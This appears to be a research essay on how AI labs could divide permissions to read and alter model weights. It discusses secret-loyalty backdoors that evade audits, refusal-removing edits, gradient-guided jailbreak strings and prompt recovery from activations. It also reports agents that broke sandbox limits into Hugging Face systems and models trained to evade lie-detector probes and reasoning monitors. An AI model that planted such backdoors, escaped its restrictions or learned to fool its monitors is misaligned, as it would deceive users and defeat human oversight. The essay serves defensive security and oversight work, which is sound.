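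Poisoning public data is unreliable, since the attacker can't tell whether the text will survive the developer's filters. Data for the later stages of training is mostly private, so poisoning it usually takes an insider, who can also study the filters first. Someone who chooses training examples can change the weights without permission to edit them, so control over training data belongs in the same permission class as changing stored weights.

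Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built a limited version of a secret loyalty to see whether auditors could find it. They trained Qwen models of three sizes to encourage extreme actions, including violence, that would benefit one politician, but to do so only when the user already held extreme views that favoured that politician. In new conversations with such users, the behaviour appeared about 70% of the time at every size. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user's views did not fit, and in at most 1% where they favoured a different politician.

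Auditors who could only talk to the models did badly. Five standard questioning techniques had a 0% detection rate unless the auditor knew which politician the model favoured. Knowing what kind of user set off the behaviour did not help. When the auditor knew the politician, the best technique reached 17% on one model. An automated auditing agent also couldn't reliably tell the loyal models from ordinary ones unless it knew both the politician and what set off the behaviour.

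These samples were small (30 answers for each technique, model and level of knowledge), and the loyalty was narrower than the kind Banerjee and Aarne fear most. Installing it took about 60,000 conversations, whereas a simple trigger, a fixed phrase that produced a fixed reply, worked every time after fewer than 1,000 training examples. Checking the training data worked better than questioning the model. When about 3% of the data was poisoned, an AI monitor rated a sample of 100 conversations, and one of the three it rated most suspicious was poisoned, which would be enough to start an investigation.

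Lamerton and Roger did not test auditors with read access. They think such auditors might do better, because earlier researchers detected simpler backdoors with probes. If so, a lab that restricts read access too tightly makes misuse of write access harder to catch.

### Whether tampering is easy to spot

Banerjee and Aarne expect developers to notice direct changes to the weights, so they give these a lower priority than poisoned data. In one of their examples, an attacker sets many weights to zero, and the developer can see the zeros in the file. In the other, an attacker adds random noise, which makes the model's predictions suddenly worse. The developer can see this by comparing the model's loss (its average prediction error) with the record for earlier checkpoints.

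Both examples are crude attempts to damage a model, but a targeted edit can avoid both signs. The refusal edit of Arditi and colleagues barely changed the scores on most general tests, and it doesn't require filling the file with zeros. A developer who ran only those tests could easily approve the edited model, although one who also sent it harmful requests would soon notice the difference.

A narrow loyalty is harder to see because most requests never bring it out. Lamerton and Roger measured how far each loyal model had drifted from the original on ordinary conversations with the *KL divergence*,

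KL = Σ P(v) log(P(v)/Q(v)),

where P(v) and Q(v) are the probabilities that the original and altered models give to a possible next token v, and the sum covers all tokens. Identical predictions give 0. The same number is the expected rise in loss when the altered model predicts text that follows the original's probabilities. For the three main models, it was at most 0.0043. That means the altered model gave the original's tokens about 0.4% less probability on average, which would hardly show up as a sudden jump in a loss curve.

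Banerjee and Aarne worry about an attacker who swaps in a separately trained model, and they recommend checksums, which would also catch an unauthorised edit to an approved file. But a checksum of the weights can't detect a steering vector added in the software that runs the model for customers.

Quiet degradation is harder to assess, because the evidence is mostly indirect. Banerjee and Aarne think performance tests will reveal sabotage fairly easily. That is surely true of a large drop in performance, but a small one is harder to detect. If a saboteur lowers a model's success rate on coding tasks from 80% to 79%, a tester who gives each version a separate random sample of tasks needs about 25,000 tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. Giving both versions the same tasks would reduce that number, but the saboteur could also confine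 the damage to a subject the test doesn't cover.

Unintended changes show how misuse of the power to modify a model might look. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), two open models altered to remove refusals also became more optimistic on an unrelated betting task. The altered Gemma model bet on a rise 12.2 points more often than the original, and the altered Qwen model 7.4 points more often. Someone who tested only refusals and general ability would have missed the change in betting.

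The ranking in *AI Integrity* therefore seems right for outsiders, who can publish poisoned text but can't reach the weights. It is less convincing for staff with write access, because a targeted edit or a steering vector may be quicker for them than poisoning a dataset and may leave fewer traces where a developer normally checks.

### What someone can learn by reading

Read access can expose both the model's design and its users' text.

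Even very limited access may let an outsider learn something about a model's design. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators could work out a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it assigns to tokens, citing 2024 work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues. That team recovered the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models through the company's public interface.

The reason is simple algebra. The final layer turns an activation h, with d numbers, into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

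z = Wh

The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, but every list of scores z is a combination of only d columns of W, where d is the width of the model. Someone who collects more than d lists can therefore learn d by counting how many are linearly independent.

Access to activations makes recovering W even easier. Suppose d is 2 and one row of W is (w₁, w₂). If the activation (1, 0) gives a score of 3 and (1, 1) gives a score of 5, then w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 2. In a real model, d independent pairs of activations and scores would similarly determine all of W, apart from rounding. The earlier layers would be much harder to recover because they are nonlinear. Still, a lab that lets someone read activations but not weights may be revealing some of the weights.

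Trade secrets can also leak by accident. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who works for several AI companies could carry knowledge from one to another. An evaluator who studies a company's safety classifiers also learns their weaknesses, and that information would help an attacker if it got out.

The risk to users is more direct, because an activation can reveal the text that produced it. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that if a standard transformer is trained from random weights, the probability that two different prompts give the same activation at the last token is zero. The proof treats weights as exact real numbers, but computers round them, so the team also looked for such collisions in practice and found none in about 5 billion comparisons.

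They then recovered prompts from activations. The method works because the activation at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. A program tries candidates for the first token until one produces the given activation, then keeps that token and moves on to the second. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a 20-token prompt takes at most about a million attempts, although there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of that length.

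On 100 such prompts, the program recovered every token, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. It also recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts from compressed versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, taking about two minutes per prompt for Mistral and nine for Llama. Adding a little random noise wouldn't protect the text, because recovery still works when the error is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

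These experiments assume that the attacker has the activations for every position at one layer and can run the same model. Recovery from the last activation alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues offer no efficient method for it. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) tested a different method on ten-token prompts in GPT-2. Widening the search raised the share of prompts recovered perfectly from 66.9% to 97.5%. Most of the errors involved common function words, so even an imperfect recovery tended to reveal the names and other content that a user would most want to keep private. The method took up to about 30 seconds per token, compared with 0.65 seconds for the original method.

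Restricting someone to a model's outputs reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the proof from activations to the model's next-token probabilities, and notes that other researchers have often recovered prompts from those probabilities in practice.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that a company storing activations should protect them as carefully as the original text. This seems right, at least when the company keeps them for every position. A safety team that saves activations from customer conversations so it can run new probes later has, in effect, saved the conversations. Keeping only the probe's score would reveal far less, but the team couldn't test for something else later.

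### When reading substitutes for changing

Gradients blur the boundary between the two powers. A gradient can show how a small change in the input would affect a chosen score, such as how likely the model is to comply with a harmful request. An attacker can use this to search for a string that gets past the model's refusals.

The comparison by Arditi and colleagues includes a 2023 gradient-guided attack of this kind, which produces a separate string for each request. The table gives success rates for models with their default instructions.

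| Model | Weight edit | Gradient-guided input |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 83.5% |
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 34.5% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 36.0% |

On the Qwen models, someone who could only compute gradients did about as well as someone who could edit the weights. On the Llama models, the person limited to gradients did better, although editing the weights would have worked better without the default instructions.

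The two attacks may work in a similar way. Arditi and colleagues examined one adversarial string in Qwen 1.8B and found that it strongly suppressed the refusal direction, so harmful requests looked much like harmless ones inside the model. A random string of the same length had no such effect. This was one string on one small model, but it suggests that some inputs can temporarily have the same effect as the permanent edit.

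A string found by inspecting the model can't fully replace an edit. The attacker has to search again for each request, whereas an edit works on all of them. The string also appears in the conversation, where a filter might catch it. It affects only conversations that contain it, so it can't give every customer a model with a hidden loyalty.

The string is just text, so anyone can copy it. Arditi and colleagues note that it is unclear how well strings found on one model work on another, but that uncertainty mostly disappears if the attacker computed the gradients on an exact copy of the model that customers use. A lab therefore has good reason to control who may request gradients and what may leave its servers afterwards.

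### Comparing the two powers

The table compares misuse while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

| | Read access | Write access |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Exposed conversations, lost trade secrets, better hostile inputs | Anything from one person's unrestricted copy to a widely used model with a hidden loyalty |
| Reversibility | Nobody can take leaked information back | The developer can restore a clean checkpoint, but not undo what the altered model did |
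| Visibility | The model stays the same, so only records of access may show misuse | Crude changes show up in tests, but targeted ones may not |
| People affected | Those whose activations the person can see, and possibly victims of a leaked hostile input | Nobody else directly on a test copy, potentially every user on a live model |

Write access to a live model or its stored weights is the more dangerous power. One change can affect millions of people who have no way of knowing about it. Banerjee and Aarne illustrate this with a fictional coding agent that inserts security flaws into American software. The developer discovers the tampering after nine months and can replace the agent in a day, but companies and government agencies have to rewrite years' worth of software because nobody can tell which parts are safe.

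Misuse of read access is worse in one respect, because a developer can restore a modified model but can't make someone forget a trade secret or a user's medical history. Some read access is also more dangerous than some write access. A researcher who can download stored activations from a million conversations might expose all of them, while one who steers an isolated test copy on invented prompts can't expose a customer's text or alter a customer's answer. A lab that treated all read access as safer than all write access would guard the test copy more carefully than the stored activations.

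### How open weights alter the comparison

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can read and change their own copy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people can modify such models arbitrarily, use them without oversight and spread them irreversibly, though it also says these models decentralise power and make safety research possible. It says the best open models are only several months behind the best closed ones. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes the technical methods for reducing these risks as immature.

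Many people already use this freedom to remove safeguards. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models without safeguards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other users had made 8,164 compressed copies, which are easier to run on ordinary computers. People published about 89 new originals a month before an automated removal tool appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months.

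An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), used a different search and counted 11,598 such models, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. That makes roughly 179 million downloads in total, though one person can download many models. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications built on models without safeguards and classified 25% of them as explicitly malicious. The other 75% could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

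The copies make these changes almost impossible to reverse. One account responsible for 936 of the compressed copies has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, but those were only 11% of the total. The original developer can still restore its own unaltered checkpoint, but this does not affect the other copies.

Publishing a model also lets the people who repackage it tamper with it. According to 10a Labs, three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. If someone running one of those accounts added a hidden trigger, it could reach many users who had never heard of them, and the developer's internal permissions would not prevent it. Users can reduce this risk by downloading the original, if they know where it came from.

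Releasing a model's weights reduces some of the risks of inspection. People who run the model on their own computers don't have to send their text or activations to the developer, and the developer has already given up the secrets in the weights. But anyone can now compute gradients and use them to search for hostile inputs that work on other people's deployments of the same model.

Open models also affect how much a closed lab should worry about its own staff. An employee who secretly removes refusals from a closed model gains relatively little if an open model without refusals is nearly as capable. The extra danger is what the closed model can do that the open one can't, and with a lead of several months that could still be a great deal in areas such as hacking. Secret loyalties are different, because the attacker wants to influence people who trust a particular model. An open model that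 few of those people use is no substitute, so it gives a closed lab no reason to relax controls on changes to the model it serves.

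## Dividing the powers inside a lab

A lab that keeps its weights private still has to let its own staff work with them. RAND, an American research institute, interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) and found them divided over how many people should have access. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary or unworkable. RAND pointed out that most work with weights doesn't require full read access, so a lab can give people narrower interfaces. Someone who runs probes through such an interface can't copy the weights.

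The table below, which is a synthesis, assigns the five permission classes to seven roles.

| Role | Observe | Intervene on a test copy | Intervene on a live model | Change stored weights | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability researchers | Yes, without customer text by default | Yes | No | No | No |
| Alignment auditors | Yes, including training data | Yes | Approve or refuse | Approve or refuse | Approve or refuse |
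| Post-training teams | Yes, without customer text by default | Yes | No | Propose | No |
| Live-service engineers | Performance figures only | Yes, to test software | Temporary, with approval | Install approved files | Send approved files |
| Security staff | Access records and checksums only | No | Stop or roll back | Verify the file | Approve or refuse |
| Executives | Reports only | No | Order a stop | Refuse | Propose or refuse |
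| AI research agents | Yes, for an assigned task | Yes, in isolation | No | Propose | No |

Interpretability researchers need test copies of the model to check their explanations, but they don't need the live model. If they find a useful edit, the post-training team can propose it. Their work doesn't require sending weights elsewhere. Because activations can reveal customer text, the researchers don't see that text by default.

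Alignment auditors check models for deception and hidden goals. Lamerton and Roger found that checking the training data exposed a secret loyalty better than questioning the model did, so auditors need access to that data. They also need copies of the model for experiments, such as suppressing its ability to recognize when it is being tested. Auditors approve changes and releases but don't carry them out, because otherwise they would be checking their own work.

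Post-training teams fine-tune a raw model until it follows instructions and refuses some requests, so they constantly observe and experiment on copies. They need approval only when a candidate is about to replace the model in use or become the starting point for other models. A team that trains 200 candidates and ships two would need two approvals. The approval has to cover the training data as well, since whoever chooses the examples can change the weights. The team could skip this check if it had access to the live model or permission to release.

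Live-service engineers keep the model running, and usually need only speed and error rates to do so. They test new software on a copy. Because they already handle the files, they also carry out approved trials, installations and transfers, but they can't approve any of these themselves.

Security staff need to know who used which permission and whether a file has changed. They can detect changes with a *checksum*, a short code computed from a file's contents, without seeing the weights. Giving them activations or test copies would only create another group that an attacker could bribe. They can stop a live model because they may be the first to notice an intrusion, and they vote on releases because they can't protect a copy once it has left the lab.

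Executives decide whether a product launches, and they can do that from reports. They don't need a test copy of the model because they can ask a researcher to run an experiment. They can stop or refuse a change but can't make one. AI agents may observe and experiment because research requires it. But every copy of an agent can share the same flaw, so a person must approve anything that would reach users or leave the lab.

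### Two approvals, expiry dates and emergencies

Dual approval means a change takes effect only if two people agree to it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend it before any model goes into production. They also want an independent check that the deployed model matches the authorised checkpoint, and a log of who approved the model, what tests they ran and how the model should behave.

To change stored weights, a post-training engineer would submit the candidate file with its checksum, training data and intended effect. An auditor would test that exact file and sign the checksum. A service engineer would then install the file using software that rejects any file without both signatures. A release would also need a signature from security staff.

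Requiring a second person to approve each change to a model makes researchers wait and takes time auditors could have spent looking for new problems. The safeguard fails most easily when the second person approves a change without reviewing it, which is tempting if a refusal would delay a launch. In its general catalogue of security controls, the US standards agency NIST asks for two people with the expertise to judge the change and suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder.

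Even a careful auditor can miss a narrow loyalty, as Lamerton and Roger's experiments showed. A saboteur could also split one harmful change into several that each look harmless. Auditors should therefore compare a candidate model with both its immediate predecessor and the last version they examined thoroughly.

Temporary permissions limit how long someone can exploit a mistaken grant of access or a stolen account. In 2024, OpenAI described a system in which access to weights can require several approvals and can expire after a set period. Temporary permissions can also interrupt research, since a one-week permission may run out in the middle of a two-week experiment. If the lab renews permissions automatically to avoid this, the expiry date provides little protection.

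Ending a permission also doesn't undo what was done with it. An engineer with one day's permission to steer a live model could leave the steering vector on afterwards, so the change needs its own end date. Similarly, a researcher still has any files they downloaded before their permission ended.

A case reported by The Next Web in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* shows that expiring keys give only partial protection. A few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, then used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took any weights. A key that expired after a day would have been less useful to the contractors, but they could have obtained another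 for as long as the flaw remained.

Emergencies need a different rule, because waiting for a second signature may do more harm than the signature prevents. If a model starts giving dangerous medical advice at night, one engineer should be able to shut the model down, switch off a steering vector or reload the last approved checkpoint. The engineer shouldn't be able to install anything new, because a saboteur could then fake an emergency to get a change through. Someone outside the engineer's team should review what happened afterward, perhaps within one working day.

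Emergency rollbacks to an approved checkpoint, subject to review, cause researchers little disruption beyond the occasional interrupted trial. This arrangement fails if staff begin to call routine work an emergency, or if the reviewer reports to the person under review. An attacker might also provoke a rollback to exploit a weakness in the older checkpoint that the newer one lacks, so labs should withdraw approval from old checkpoints with known problems.

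### What labs and standards bodies have published

RAND's report defines five security levels by the attackers each could probably stop. Level 1 covers amateurs, and level 2 covers professional hackers looking for an easy target. Level 3 adds criminal gangs and insiders, and level 4 adds most operations by leading state groups. Level 5 adds the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach this level. Level 3 is the first to include approval by several people for sensitive access.

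RAND considered only theft, copying and imitation of weights, and explicitly left integrity aside. Some of its measures also protect integrity, such as frequently comparing systems with a trusted configuration. But a limit on how fast data can leave a server, which makes it hard to steal a model that takes up terabytes, doesn't stop someone from tampering with the weights, because the data for an edit travels into the server. That data can also be small. A rank-one edit to a matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns takes only 20,000 numbers, or about 40 kilobytes at two bytes each.

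Later documents from the labs also cover modification. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) addresses both theft and unauthorised modification of weights, because either could let someone remove the safeguards. It recommends security level "2+" for models that could help with serious misuse, such as weapons or cyberattacks. This may include background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team and a search of the training data for tampering. Level 3, for models that substantially accelerate AI development, may add measures that prevent anyone from getting access alone. However, Google DeepMind judges that baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, are enough to address misuse by insiders at the capability levels it describes.

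Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends stricter controls for models that could replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. Even malicious insiders with the highest level of access should gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. The controls should account for unauthorised changes to models and restrict everyone up to the chief executive. Anthropic recommends this for the whole industry but says it can't commit to following the recommendation alone. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was surprised that the company wouldn't try very hard to meet the standard it recommends for everyone.

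Anthropic plans to log all critical development activity and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It already does some of this. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that people review code before it enters shared codebases, which hold some of its research code and most of the code it uses directly to develop models. It also said that automated monitoring covered a large majority of employees' use of its coding agent. According to a commentary on a later report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), offline monitoring still missed some employees and some use on sensitive clusters. An unauthorised change would probably matter most on those clusters.

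OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is one of twelve company policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The framework's second version, from April 2025, calls for least privilege and formal approval of changes to systems and infrastructure. It doesn't appear to set separate rules for reading and altering weights.

The most ambitious standard so far is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a draft for RAND's highest security level. Its objectives include integrity, and it is meant to let labs reach that level by 2028 or 2029. It places weights in isolated "enclaves", where only tested and cryptographically signed code can run. It also assigns staff one of five sensitivity levels, with deeper vetting at each, and requires dual authorisation for critical operations on protected models.

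Training, fine-tuning and interpretability all take place inside the enclaves. The draft's overview therefore separates people who work close to the weights from everyone else, but it doesn't separate people who read the weights from people who change them. A lab could add that division by signing a different program for each group and giving interpretability researchers one that can't save altered weights.

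| Document | Theft of weights | Unauthorised alteration | Insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Covered | Outside its scope | From level 3 |
| Google DeepMind | Covered | Covered | Extra measures from level 2+ |
| Anthropic | Covered | Covered | Up to the chief executive, as an industry recommendation |
| OpenAI | Covered | General change approval | Least privilege |
| Thiergart and colleagues | Covered | Covered | Graded vetting and dual authorisation |

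Ordinary standards are less demanding. NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) covers security during training, deployment and maintenance, but it assumes a moderate-impact system and isn't written for chatbots.

### What happened at xAI

Elon Musk's company xAI had three public failures with its chatbot Grok in 2025. All three concerned the instructions given to the model, and at least two involved a change that one employee made without permission. In February, users found that Grok's *system prompt*, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone. xAI removed the instruction.

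At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on the social network X. The bot began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated posts. xAI said that the change was unauthorised, directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and violated company policy. The company already had a review process for prompt changes. It said that this change had bypassed the process, but didn't explain how.

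xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and set up a monitoring team that worked around the clock. Less than two months later, the bot praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic messages. xAI blamed an update to code outside the language model, which had left outdated instructions active for 16 hours. It didn't describe this update as unauthorised, so a rule against bypassing review might not have prevented it.

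As far as xAI's statements show, nobody edited Grok's weights or activations directly in these incidents. A system prompt is an input, so changing one doesn't fall under any of the five permission classes. But one employee could affect a very large number of users at once by changing the prompt, as with a steering vector or a weight edit, and a written review process didn't prevent the change. The lab needs software that blocks such a change until a second person has approved it.

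Publishing prompts lets outsiders check them, but the same remedy doesn't work for weights. Anyone can read a sentence that tells a model to ignore criticism of Musk, but a weight file is billions of numbers, and publishing it would give the model away. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a malicious system prompt could also contain the trigger for a backdoor in the weights, so a lab should require dual approval for prompts that reach all its users.

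### Who could refuse an executive

Banerjee and Aarne point out that executives can override security controls, present unusual access as a business need, and influence the people who review it. A junior engineer may have more direct access to training but has less power over the reviewers.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that people who seize power have usually needed the cooperation of many others, who could refuse, and that a leader needs fewer people if AI systems do the work. In a lab, an executive who wants a model with a secret loyalty currently needs engineers to train it and auditors who miss the loyalty or keep quiet about it. If AI agents did both jobs, the executive might need no human accomplice. At least one approver should therefore be a person outside the executive's direct control, and two agents that run on the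 same model shouldn't count as two approvers.

A refusal offers little protection if the executive can dismiss the person who refuses or rewrite the rule. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether the company's risk assessment and deployment plans are adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The assessment needs both bodies' approval only if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to risks other developers already create. The board must approve changes to the policy, and staff can report violations anonymously. These arrangements make misconduct harder to hide, but the policy doesn't give an auditor a veto over a particular change to a model.

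Google DeepMind leaves deployment decisions to "the appropriate governance function" without identifying it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside critique, calls the framework's governance section thin and says the company still relies on internal judgment.

A lab could give refusals more force by requiring the board's consent before anyone dismisses the chief auditor. It could also require two approvals for changes to the permission system, as for changes to the weights, and a delay of a few days so that a board member has time to object. Executives could still stop a model immediately, since stopping it doesn't install anything.

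None of this would restrain an executive who controls the board. Customers might sometimes be able to refuse changes to a model. The security company HiddenLayer says in *NSPM-11 Elevates AI Security from Best Practice to National Security Requirement* that a US national security memorandum requires mechanisms that prevent anyone from materially modifying AI systems without the government's knowledge and approval. That could protect a government from a lab's executive, but it wouldn't protect the public if the government wanted the models to be loyal to it.

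### AI agents that work on models

An AI agent with access to a lab's systems can do much of what a malicious employee can. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, note that most US government rules on insider risk define an insider as a person, which excludes AI agents. A lab could easily repeat the mistake by letting an agent work through an employee's account. The agent would have all the employee's permissions, including those its task doesn't need. Each agent should have its own account, with permissions that end when the task does.

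Telling an agent to stay within its permissions isn't enough. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI's models got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. The paper recommends that independent assessors check what agents are allowed to do and whether agents can bypass those limits.

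An agent should not be able to alter the model it is running on. It could weaken the features that its overseers monitor, and the lab would then be running a model that nobody had tested. Even an honest agent could make a bad edit that damaged its ability to notice the error. For research, it can work on an isolated copy of the model and report the results to a person, who decides whether to use them.

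A rule about successors is harder to write, because models already write code that labs use in training. Anthropic warns in its policy that models in wide use inside AI companies may have opportunities to manipulate both their successors' training and the evidence about whether those successors are safe. A ban on all influence over successors would rule out much of the coding that models do now. A narrower rule would let an agent propose code, data and experiments, but require a person to start any training run whose result might reach users. The person would also choose the final checkpoint and make sure that the agent hadn't written the tests used to judge it.

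Even this would leave open one route, *subliminal learning*, in which a model with some trait, such as a preference, writes seemingly unrelated data and a second model picks up the trait by training on it. A person reading the data might see nothing wrong. Banerjee and Aarne explain that this works only if both models come from the same base model. That is often the case when a lab uses one version of a model to produce training data for the next. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model wrote each sample. A lab could also use a model from a different family to write the data for its most sensitive training.

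Thiergart and colleagues are stricter about agents than the role table is. In their draft, AI models run experiments only outside the enclaves that hold protected weights. This would make theft and tampering harder, but it would also prevent agents from directly studying the internals of the lab's most capable models. The draft treats misaligned AI as an insider threat but doesn't yet include measures designed specifically for it. The stricter rule seems right for agents that can plausibly escape an isolated copy, and the incident at OpenAI suggests that labs shouldn't assume their agents can't escape.

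### The case against strict division

The most obvious objection to strict division is that it would slow safety research. An interpretability study may involve thousands of small interventions, and the study would be impossible if each one needed approval. Giving researchers standing permission to use test copies avoids this problem, because they ask once and then work freely on those copies.

Safety fixes are a harder case. If a post-training team finds a way to make a model less deceptive, users keep the more deceptive model while the auditors test the new one. Rolling back doesn't help if the old version has the same problem. For urgent fixes, a lab could keep two approvers on call and let them run a shorter set of tests, with full testing afterwards. That would still be slower than letting the team act alone, and the shorter tests would sometimes miss problems.

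Wider restrictions on information disrupt a lab's work more. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) studied how to protect the ideas behind AI models by dividing knowledge among teams. They expect basic measures to impose little burden, but think the highest levels, with isolated facilities and limits on researchers' travel and communication, would change how labs work. A researcher who can't discuss an odd result with colleagues may never find out what caused it. But a lab doesn't need most of these restrictions to protect a model's integrity, because it can stop researchers from changing the production model while still letting them discuss it.

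Small teams can't fill seven separate roles. A company with five employees might have one person who trains the model, runs the servers and handles security. The company can still require a second employee to approve each change to the model its customers use, which is the separation that matters most. If nobody else understands the change, the company could pay an outside reviewer, though that would be slow and would reveal some of its secrets to the reviewer.

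The objection about power is more serious. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that dividing up work on data filters concentrates power among the few people who know the whole process. Approvers would have similar power. An auditor could block a fix to protect a friend's project, or approve a harmful change in return for a favour. Rotating approvers and requiring written reasons for each decision would make such abuse harder, and the team could appeal a refusal to a different auditor or to the board. An approver who can't make changes also needs someone else's help to plant a loyalty in the model, which one engineer could do alone if the powers weren't divided.

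## Deciding whether inspection results may be used in training

An interpretability researcher who is only allowed to observe a model can still end up changing it if the training team uses the researcher's measurements, such as a probe's scores, as a training signal. This can happen without anyone giving the researcher new permissions, because the scores only have to reach the program that computes the reward.

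### How a reading becomes a change

Suppose a lab has a probe that detects lying. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. To discourage lies, the team could subtract the probe's score from the reward for the task:

R = R_task − λp(h)

Here p(h) is the probability that the model is lying, as the probe estimates it from the activation h, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The probe doesn't change the model, but the next update changes the model's weights so that answers with a low p(h) become more common.

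The model can lower its score by lying less, or by lying in a way the probe misses. In the earlier toy example, a probe along v = (0, 1, 0) gave a reading of 1 for the activation (2, 1, 0). If training moves that activation to (2, 0, 1), the reading falls to 0, although the third number may now carry the same information to later layers. The model may not need to learn anything new. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* describes a hypothetical model that already has two ways of deceiving, only one of which sets off the probe, so a penalty on that one leaves the other unchanged.

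A team can also compute the gradient through the probe, which shows how to change each weight to lower the score. With a reward alone, training has to find these changes by trial and error.

Inspection results can also affect training less directly. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, ranked the training data behind a harmful behaviour in the open model OLMo 2. It then removed the 30,000 highest-ranked examples, or swapped their labels, and retrained the model. The readings affected what the model learned, even though no probe score was used in a reward.

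All these methods change stored weights, so they should need the same permissions as fine-tuning.

### When models learned to satisfy the detector

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. They trained a lie detector on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. They gave undetected lies a reward of 2, the truth 1 and detected lies −1, to imitate human raters who prefer a pleasing lie unless something alerts them to it.

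If the detector catches a share t of lies, a model that lies without regard to the detector earns on average

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t,

which is more than the truth earns only when t is below one third. Yet models trained by trial and error lied in over 85% of their answers even when the detector caught nearly 70% of the lies in the dataset. They had apparently learned which lies it missed.

A more sensitive detector greatly reduced lying. When the detector caught 95% of lies, the trained model lied in only 8% of its answers. A strong penalty for drifting away from the honest starting model also helped. Models trained on fixed pairs of answers with direct preference optimisation (DPO) lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates, probably because they couldn't try new answers during training and learn which ones earned a reward.

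The detector remained somewhat useful even on the deceptive models. Many of their lies scored just below the alarm threshold but well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also caused more false alarms.

Other experiments found that a good detector can be a bad reward. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) found that a simple probe could identify correct arithmetic solutions almost perfectly in a small Qwen model, but performance collapsed when they added the probe to the reward. Monitors of written reasoning have the same problem. Cundy and Gleave cite a 2025 experiment in which Bowen Baker and colleagues penalised reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat. The model's reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor.

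### When the detector stayed reliable

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained the small model Gemma-3-1B to write fewer toxic replies. The model wrote five replies to each prompt, and they used either a probe or an ordinary text classifier to pick the least and most toxic as a training pair for DPO. They then measured how well two kinds of probe could still detect toxicity: held-out probes, trained beforehand but never used to train the model, and new probes trained afterwards.

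| Signal used in training | Toxic replies | AUROC of held-out probes | AUROC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Before training, 23% of replies were toxic. Surprisingly, training with the text classifier, which doesn't use activations, left the probes less accurate than training on the probes did. If that holds up, a lab can't assume its probes will keep working just because it never trains on them. But Wehner and Fritz ran each condition only once and tested toxicity on 100 prompts, so the difference between 11% and 14% toxicity is three replies.

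The researchers also computed the gradient through the probe while fine-tuning on toxic comments. The probes used in training became slightly less accurate, but new probes worked about as well as probes had before. The benefit was also small, with 35% of replies toxic, compared with 38% without the probe.

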